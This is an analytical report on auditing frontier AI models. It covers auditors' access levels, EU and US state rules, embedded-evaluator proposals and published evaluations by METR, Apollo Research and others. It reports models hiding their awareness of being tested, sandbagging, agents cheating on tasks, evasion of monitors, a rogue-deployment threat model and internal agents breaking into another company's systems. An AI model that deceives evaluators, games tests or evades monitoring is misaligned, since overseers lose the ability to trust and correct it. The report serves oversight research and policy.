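An auditor limited to the input attacks would have thought that representation rerouting had worked almost perfectly. But most of the knowledge was still in the model, and fine-tuning on at most 128 examples could recover it. The last method in the table resisted much better, but it damaged the model so badly that its writing was often not fluent.

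Recovery is a more likely explanation than new learning. The same kinds of attack raised the original model's score by only one point, and none of the four altered models in the table scored above 71% after them.

The better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Researchers from the AI Security Institute then supplied an input attack that the rest of the group had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well against 60 of the models. Fine-tuning therefore usually gave a cautious estimate of what an unfamiliar input attack could achieve, but it did not guarantee an upper limit.

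Whether queries are enough depends on the claim being tested. If a company says customers cannot get dangerous biological information out of its product by prompting it, the auditor can test this directly by trying, though they may miss the best prompt. If the company says the model no longer has the knowledge, the auditor needs to fine-tune the model to check. The second claim matters more if the weights could leak, or if the company plans to publish them or let customers fine-tune the model.

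Che and colleagues used versions of one small model, so their figures may not apply to much larger ones. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of attacks, defences and measurements for repeating such tests. It also measures how useful a model remains after tampering, which matters because a damaged model may be less dangerous even if it no longer refuses harmful requests.

### When a model recognises a test

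Apollo Research and OpenAI studied evaluation awareness in o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. They edited the reasoning and measured how often the model took covert actions, in which it secretly withholds or distorts information. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

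The researchers changed the reasoning themselves, so this is better evidence of causation than a correlation between suspicion and good behaviour would be. The two changes were also in the directions we would expect from evaluation awareness. But editing may have affected the model in other ways, and the experiments started from different rates, so the sizes of the two effects are hard to compare.

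Apollo cites these figures to argue for much deeper access to models. But this experiment only required reading and editing the model's reasoning, which a company could allow without handing over the weights.

Reading the reasoning reveals only the suspicions that a model writes down. Anthropic looked for unwritten ones in its Mythos Preview model, using probes and a second system that turns activations into text descriptions. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's published assessment, gives the results for individual turns in the test conversations:

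- 83.0% showed no sign of awareness.
- 9.4% were ambiguous.
- 6.5% showed awareness in the activations but not in the text.
- 0.8% showed it only in the text.
- 0.3% showed it in both.

Excluding the ambiguous turns, someone reading only the text would have found about one in seven of the turns that showed awareness. Anthropic also found signs of private suspicion in about 29% of whole transcripts. This figure may be more worrying, because a model that becomes suspicious early could behave differently for the rest of the conversation.

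Apollo Research also cites a separate Anthropic analysis based on text descriptions of activations. These descriptions contained signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. One AI system writes each description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from it. An accurate reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the activations, but doesn't show that everything in it is true.

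Nobody has an independent record of when a model recognised a test, so it is hard to tell how often these detectors are wrong. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by suppressing the internal signals associated with awareness in Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common, which suggests that the signals affected what the models did, whether or not "awareness" is the right name for them.

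Removing a model's written suspicions that it is being tested may not remove their effect on its behaviour. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained a model to follow a harmless coding habit more often in settings that looked like tests. They then removed from its reasoning every mention of testing they could detect. A gap of 7.0% between test-like and ordinary settings remained, and in a smaller model the remaining gap was 65.3%. If o3 also recognised some tests without saying so in its reasoning, its rate of covert actions outside tests could be higher than the 24.2% that Apollo and OpenAI measured.

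*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open models it surveyed almost never wrote about being tested. But when the researchers strengthened a specially trained model's internal signal for recognising a test, the model behaved more as it did in tests, without a matching increase in what it wrote about being tested. An auditor therefore can't treat the absence of written suspicion as proof that a model mistook a test for real use.

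The same study suggests some improvements that need no deeper access. Awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. It also disappeared, even in capable models, when the researchers removed instructions that prompted the model to reflect on its own thinking. A tester who can only send queries can choose more plausible tasks and leave out such instructions, but may have no good way to check whether these changes also remove unwritten awareness.

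### Planted faults and natural ones

Queries worked best when a fault appeared in ordinary answers. With chat alone, the investigator in AuditBench reliably identified models that flattered users, promoted themselves or tried to form emotional bonds. It also found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. Queries gave much weaker evidence that a fault or ability was absent, especially after someone had trained the model to hide it.

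Researchers plant faults because they need to know the right answer before they can score an auditor. The resulting success rates may overstate or understate how often auditors would find faults that arise by accident in normal training.

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training tends to change a small, readable part of a model's internals, while a natural fault might be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may also work better on their sandbaggers than on a model that underperforms for reasons of its own, which might resist attempts to bring out its abilities.

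But planted faults can also be unusually hard to find. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their sandbaggers to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it. A model that decided for itself to underperform might have to work out when to do it and how to avoid suspicion, and an auditor might be able to read that reasoning. The model might also represent its deception more clearly, which would make the deception easier for probes to detect.

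An auditor's failures in these trials are therefore more informative than its successes. If a competent team misses a planted fault, its methods can miss faults of that kind. A team that finds the planted fault may still miss a natural one, and researchers can plant only the kinds of fault they have already thought of.

The trials also included a far higher proportion of violations than an auditor may encounter in practice. In the 1967 test, eight of every 18 weapons were fake, and inspectors with X-rays caught 62% of the fakes while rejecting 5% of the real weapons. If inspectors with the same error rates examined a stockpile in which one weapon in 100 was fake, about eight of every nine weapons they called fake would be real. Nobody knows how common hidden faults are in frontier models, but if they are rare, an auditor would need a second, independent check before accusing a company of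 hiding one.

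## Access rights proposed and enacted for AI auditors

In controlled trials, the organisers decide how much each team can see, but with a commercial model the developer usually decides, unless a law or a public promise limits its choice. Rules for AI auditors are newer and much shorter than arms control treaties, but they have to settle many of the same questions, including who picks the inspector and whether anyone can demand access or only ask for it.

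### Three levels of access

Rules that call for "appropriate" access are of little use until someone specifies what that access includes. In May 2026 RUSI, a British defence research institute, gathered about 40 experts to work on the problem. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that the field still had no shared working definition of access. Charnock and colleagues had proposed one in January, with three levels that each combine access to the model, information about it and time to study it.

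| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, including to training checkpoints and a version without safety training; the model's written reasoning; filters the auditor can switch off | System prompt and tools; sensitive topics in the training data; brief statements about the company's own tests; how its safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
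| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Also the company's test methods and the model's settings in use | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and unrestricted fine-tuning | Also the contents of the training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

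AL1 is black-box access, but it gives auditors much more than ordinary customers get. Auditors can switch off the filters and query a version of the model without safety training, so they can tell whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability.

The step from AL1 to AL2 probably matters most because it adds fine-tuning. In Che and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning recovered knowledge that queries had missed. Charnock and colleagues think companies can clearly provide AL2 access today.

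The company still chooses the level, and it may offer more of one kind of access and less of another. Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind is a poor substitute for another, since an auditor with only a few days cannot make much use of a model's activations. But over a 20-day audit, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the auditor tested. The distinction between a "significant jump" and a "step change" is also vague enough for a company to argue for AL2 when an auditor would want AL3.

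### What European law can demand

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when a company's documents leave unclear whether the company is complying, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

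The Commission chooses the evaluator and can require the company to provide access to the model by a set deadline. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a company that withholds access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Article 92 provides for access to a model but does not mention visits to a company's buildings. Under Article 75, if one company makes both a model and a product built on it, such as a chatbot, the Commission's AI Office has the powers of a product-safety authority over that product. EU product law includes unannounced inspections among these powers. But the inspections are for checking whether the product meets the rules for AI products, not how the company manages the dangers of its most advanced models. The Act also exempts research, testing and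 development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission might struggle to demand access to a model that a company uses only internally.

A separate Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, covers routine outside testing. It requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). The developer picks these evaluators, who can ask for access but cannot demand it. The developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or if it has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator.

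A developer can meet the Code's standard of "appropriate" access through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these terms to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and treat AL1 as the minimum, but they accept that others may read the Code differently.

The Code defines best practice as what model providers generally accept, so the companies partly set the standard they must meet. If they all refuse to let auditors fine-tune their models, refusing remains normal practice. One company that grants more access could also raise the standard for the rest. The Code is firmer about time and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. As of January 2026, no company appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days.

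### Declarations in California and New York, audits in Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, resembles an arms control treaty that requires declarations but does not provide for inspections. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must disclose how much outsiders were involved in assessing it. They must also send the state summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of models, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger.

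New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Neither state requires an outside audit or gives officials a right to test a model. Under both laws, a developer that wants an auditor picks its own, and the auditor can only ask for access. State lawyers who suspect a violation can still demand documents in an investigation, but they would need some idea of what to ask for.

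California's legislature went further in 2024 by passing SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits starting in 2026, but the governor vetoed it.

Illinois has adopted a similar duty in SB 315. From 2028, large developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law's requirements for them, as quoted by Charnock, Williams and colleagues. Each developer chooses its own auditor and can hire a different one the next year. An auditor who wants to see more than the developer will show has no obvious way to insist.

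The audit also checks compliance with the law, which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes assessments that review a developer's own work from those that apply independent methods. The audit Illinois requires looks closer to the first kind. Because each developer writes its own framework, a company that promised little could pass more easily than one that promised a lot.

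Evidence from pollution audits suggests that it matters who picks the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported on a two-year experiment in which they randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limits, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement cannot be credited to random assignment alone. Illinois nevertheless still lets the audited company hire and pay its auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

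### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026, and on 3 December they agreed on its first deadlines. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), each company must hire an external auditor and set up an internal team by 31 December, both to monitor the safety of its models.

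Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Faisal notes that it has no penalty for missing a deadline. Each company hires its own auditor, and neither the auditor nor the government can use the accord to compel a company to grant access. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January, so the companies are due to hire auditors before agreeing on the standards for the controls.

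A company can also promise to hire an auditor without specifying what the auditor may see. OpenAI has presented its November agreements with four outside assessors as part of keeping its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, accepts that this may be true but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September.

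### Proposed terms for embedded evaluators

Such pledges prompted several proposals for what employee-level access should involve. The most detailed is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. It sets out seven questions that a company and its evaluators have to settle, and recommends an answer to each:

1. **What can evaluators examine?** At a minimum, how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what limits it places on them, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use.
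2. **How do they gather information?** From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work. A company that denies a request should explain why.
3. **How long do they stay?** Continuously, because a company's safeguards change too quickly for an occasional visit to remain a good guide.
4. **When do they investigate?** All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes.
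5. **What terms apply?** Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection that both sides agree in advance.
6. **What do they publish?** A detailed report at least every three months. The company can remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but the evaluators say whether the removals affect their conclusions.
7. **Who hears about serious problems?** A named senior employee first, then the board or a similar body. As the practice matures, the most serious unresolved problems should go to a government body.

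The options for the fourth question include unannounced assessments at the evaluator's discretion, the closest match to a short-notice treaty inspection. Charnock, Williams and colleagues prefer a continuous presence. An evaluator who works in the building can ask for logs the same day they are recorded, which leaves the developer little time to alter them. But the American inspectors who lived at Votkinsk never entered the factory, and an evaluator's presence likewise helps only if the evaluator has a right to the logs.

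The recommendation on refusals is weaker than managed access under the treaty. A company would have to explain why it had withheld something but, unlike a host state, would not have to try to resolve the evaluator's question another way. Under a similar duty, an AI company might answer a question about secret training data by running the evaluator's search and showing only the result.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, concentrates on independence. It calls for evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern and that have no other significant business with those companies. Under its conditions, companies would host several organisations with different expertise, let them disagree in public, and allow evaluators to speak directly to the board. Redactions would last for a fixed period and protect only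 specific interests, such as security and privacy.

The letter also calls for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. This partly fills a gap in the Illinois law. The letter rules out payment that depends on the findings but lets companies choose their evaluators, so a company could meet every condition and still favour evaluators whose past reports were lenient. Paying evaluators from a central fund and having an outside body assign them, as in Gujarat, would address this more directly.

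Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (secretly working against their developers' intentions), wants outsiders to have the same access as insiders. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught a recent incident in which OpenAI's internal models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The paper adds that some dangers also depend on the company's procedures, which no test of the model would reveal.

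Apollo would organise the work around claims that the developer makes and the evaluator tries to disprove (*Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four, all about whether models try to subvert their developers' control over them or their successors:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
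- No model attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- The company would detect a model's reasoning about it.

These claims work like a detailed treaty declaration. One logged attempt at subversion would refute the third claim, but proving that claim would be much harder, because the evaluator would need logs of everything the models did and a reliable way to search them. Evaluators who start from the developer's claims may also miss whatever the claims leave out, as the IAEA did in Iraq before 1991. Evaluators with employee-level access could look beyond the claims if their agreement allows it. Apollo is now examining the same four areas in a pilot at OpenAI, under access rules that are limited in scope.

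Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite the US federal rule on inspecting nuclear power stations as a precedent for employee-level access. It requires an operator to give resident government inspectors free office space and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees. Staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The inspectors work for the government, so the operator cannot replace them with more lenient ones.

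### Checking another state's promises

Unlike an embedded evaluator, a government checking a rival's promises may first have to find out where the rival is training its models. In 2024 Wasil, Reed and colleagues sorted ten ways of doing this into three groups, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*:

- **Methods that need little or no cooperation.** A state can use satellites, energy data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers.
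- **Methods that depend on access.** Inspectors visit data centres, chip factories or AI developers, with the host state's permission.
- **Methods that depend on hardware.** Chips report their location or what they are being used for.

Methods in the first group can find large data centres but reveal little about what they are computing. Methods in the second group could show this, but only if the host agrees. The third group could reduce the need for visits, but states would have to agree on rules for the chips and trust that nobody had tampered with them.

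*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using six largely independent layers of verification at once. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

Layers help because a cheat has to get past all of them. If each of the six layers independently had a 40% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one caught it would be 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. If a single trick by the host defeated all three technical layers, the other three would have only a 78% chance of catching it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that developers have yet to build or properly test many of the technologies, so nobody knows how independent the layers would be in practice.

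In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for verification tools that do not exist yet. If a chip cannot reliably report what it has computed, for example, an inspector could examine the machines and their records instead.

This would remove a technical obstacle but create a political one. Inspectors would learn more secrets from reading records than from using a narrow sensor, and Coe and Vaynman think such exposure makes states refuse. Scher and Thiergart accept that their approach depends on significant political will. It would be better suited to an emergency in which governments badly wanted a deal than to a period of ordinary rivalry.

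Andersson Sundén and colleagues would use inspections more sparingly. They propose a new international organisation modelled on the one that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its first layer would be a global network that continuously monitored electricity use, chip exports, cloud computing patterns and data that operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit when something looked abnormal, when a member state asked, or as part of a routine schedule for the largest sites.

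Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states do not demand challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. Under their plan, an anomaly in the computing data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation.

Automatic triggers would also send inspectors to innocent sites. If the network covered 500 large data centres and 1% of honest ones looked abnormal in any week, it would trigger about 260 needless inspections a year. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, so an agency of similar size could handle the extra inspections, but the hosts might not tolerate them. The organisation could first ask for an explanation, though that would give a cheating host time to prepare. A host could also avoid triggers by supplying false data, or by supplying none unless the rules treated missing data as an anomaly.

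Staffing would be another difficulty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors would also need new procedures every year or two, whereas the chemical inspectors' rules from 1997 still largely work.

### The missing right to challenge

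| Question | Treaty practice | AI laws and the White House accord | Proposals for embedded evaluators | Proposals for agreements between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the inspector? | The other state or an international body | The Commission under Article 92; otherwise the developer | The developer, from independent organisations | Under the Alva Myrdal plan, a new international body |
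| How much notice? | Hours or days, fixed in the text | The Commission sets a deadline; otherwise the contract decides | Little, if evaluators are always present | An anomaly could trigger a visit |
| Can inspectors go beyond what the host declared? | Yes, under the Additional Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention | Doubtful for models used only internally | Only as far as the company agrees | Yes, if remote monitoring finds a site and the agreement allows entry |
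| What if the host withholds something? | It must try to answer the question another way | In the EU, it risks a fine | It gives reasons, and evaluators can report the gap | Negotiators would have to decide |
| Can someone demand an inspection on suspicion? | Yes, under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Only access to a model, under Article 92 | No general right | Yes, through automatic triggers in the Alva Myrdal plan |

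The last row shows the most serious gap. Article 92 comes closest to filling it, because the Commission can act on a warning and punish a refusal. But a company accused of hiding a dangerous internal model could argue that the Act does not cover the model, and Article 92 gives the Commission no right to search the company's offices or computers for it. Embedded evaluators, who might already be working in those offices, have no right to search either.

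The absence of a challenge right from AI law may matter, even though no state has ever used the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. An unused right may still deter cheating, though there is no good way to measure how much. A regulator might also find such a right easier to use than a government would, because inspecting a domestic company does not mean accusing another state.

California already receives incident reports and protects whistleblowers, so its officials may well learn of a specific suspicion about a model, but SB 53 does not let them send anyone to inspect it.

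## What outside testers and embedded evaluators have found

Outside the European Union, hardly anyone can force an AI company to admit outside evaluators. Most of what outsiders know about frontier models comes from testing public products or from work done at a company's invitation. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, did most of the published invited work, so those results may partly reflect its methods and relationships.

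### Tests that need no invitation

In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat on assigned tasks. The results cover 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

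Testers need no special access to run a released model, so they can compare rival companies' products on the same tasks and publish what they like. The large gaps in the table are informative, but the small ones are less reliable. If every scenario had the same number of runs, Grok must have cheated in at least 13 of the 25 scenarios to reach 50.9%. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so replacing a few scenarios could change the order of the top three.

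These rates apply to the chosen scenarios, and everyday work may offer more or fewer chances to cheat. A low rate may also mean that a model recognised it was being tested. Such tests also cannot cover the models that a company uses internally before release, or show whether training rewarded cheating.

Testers who get a model before its release see somewhat more. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, through an interface that showed the model's reasoning. But METR based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

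### A checklist and one interview

In 2025 Anthropic argued in a pilot report that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how a small team checked this argument between 20 August and late October. The team read unredacted drafts, a critique by Anthropic staff and samples of test data.

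METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not taught the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of the written reasoning that monitoring systems read. Anthropic first answered that any training pressure to do so had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that its answer might be wrong and revised parts of its report. Nobody could have settled the question by querying the finished model, because it was about how Anthropic had trained the model.

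METR then wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, in case the answers were misleading. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check. If a fifth of the suitable employees knew of a problem, interviewing one at random would miss it 80% of the time, and volunteers are not a random sample.

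METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might do some misaligned reasoning without writing it down. METR's draft review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the original issues. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into one model than another.

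A later review by METR (2026) was more critical. It found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the company's February 2026 claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, because its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 supported it and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field.

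### Four companies at once

Those reviews started from a developer's own argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, instead examined METR's own question of whether the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

METR could read the full written reasoning of each company's most capable internal model and ask how staff monitored AI. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security measures. It expected that to change substantially within months.

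A customer could have tested the released models for some of the means. But the opportunity depends on what agents are allowed to do inside a company and who is watching them, and no public interface shows that.

The companies could not veto the report, an improvement on earlier arrangements under which METR had to submit some reports for approval. But they decided which of their private information METR could publish, and until they approved that information, they could leave without METR announcing their departure. Four companies appear in the report, but readers cannot know whether a fifth joined and then left. METR also tried not to invite the kind of comparison between companies that Gray Swan's table provides.

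### Weak monitors and a break-in

METR's list of updates also records two three-week exercises in which it sent people to attack the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents. In one, published in March 2026, a METR employee tested part of Anthropic's monitoring and security. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI, with results in October. In both exercises, the testers found several weaknesses that were new to the company or to the field. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

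When one or two people find several weaknesses in three weeks, there are probably more. An outside tester could not have found these weaknesses without access to the monitors. A company's report of no incidents gives little reassurance if its monitors would have missed them.

OpenAI's internal models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in an actual failure rather than an exercise. A three-person METR team then spent six days at OpenAI on what METR describes as a brief investigation of the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration". Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem. The same limitation applies to the investigation, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records rather than in a product that METR could query.

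Investigators who are given access to records may not have time to read them all. Three people each reading a page a minute for ten hours a day would finish about 11,000 pages in six days. Investigators with more material than that have to search selectively or let AI models do some of the reading, and then check a sample by hand. They also depend on the records being genuine. METR warned in October that AI systems could start covering up their misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their logging tools as critical security infrastructure.

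### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's longest stay ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

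Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the case rests on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

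Inside access changed this estimate by adding the scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models' scores make that reading much harder to defend. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR learned when each internal model became available to most employees, so it could put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

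METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. These findings came from records and interviews. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

### What outsiders could have worked out

Some public evidence already suggested the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as a few years earlier, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues disputed, used the figure to estimate how much AI had multiplied each researcher's effective output. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every economic model Kwa tried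 gave a multiplier above two.

That would not double the speed at which models improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute, and researchers looking for better methods also need computers for their experiments. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, and AI multiplies researchers' labour by L. They then find better methods √L times as fast. If better methods used to provide a share s of all progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress speeds up by a factor of:

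A = (1 − s) + s√L

If L is 2 and s is between a half and two thirds, A is only about 1.2 to 1.3. Kwa's factor was a minimum, so the true figure could have been higher, but the code counts were far from enough to show that progress had doubled.

L would have to be roughly 6 to 9 for A to reach 2. Cotra thinks it may now need to be about 10, because the easiest improvements are made first. Anthropic employees estimated their own speed-up at 12 on average, but they did so in informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, and METR treated this as very loose evidence.

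### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also allowed a comparison of Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one private indicator that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

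The public wording was consistent with the private estimate, but readers could not tell from it whether Anthropic meant 1.2 or 1.97. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic did publicly lower its confidence in the statement, because its models were reaching the top of the scale on its most concrete tests.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. By Cotra's summary, the company crosses it when its models' overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the early warning threshold. In its early November filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic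 wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks it already has.

Part of the disagreement may come from comparing Anthropic's current rate of progress with either its old rate or the rate it would have without AI. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Its current rate would then be 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, times what it would be without AI. An outsider who knew only that the answer was "not yet" two would have had trouble noticing this ambiguity, let alone resolving it.

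### What Anthropic held back

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's main conclusions. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including measures of progress at intermediate stages, estimates of algorithmic improvements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause of the acceleration.

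Readers who trust METR can largely accept its estimate of a twofold acceleration, but those who don't have only the benchmark analysis, whose alternative versions range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. Even METR's own readers may not reach that analysis. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduced the result simply as development "around twice as quickly" as a year ago.

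The redactions in METR's earlier work had mattered much less. Sato, answering questions for METR after its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, said the redacted material had not affected the conclusions. That material included details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR judged the redactions reasonable. The only ones that affected its assessment concerned the compute used for Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. At METR's request, Anthropic added a summary of what it had removed.

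Deep access is often valuable because it includes the most sensitive material. A checklist about a finished model reveals little, but a chart of what made the next model better could be useful to every competitor. The 2026 assessment therefore gave METR a better basis for its judgement but left the public with less information to check it.

A review can also leave out evidence without redacting it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied heavily on private test results and staff surveys. Because there were no redactions for METR to comment on, it did not consider whether Anthropic should have published those results and surveys.

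### The October and November agreements

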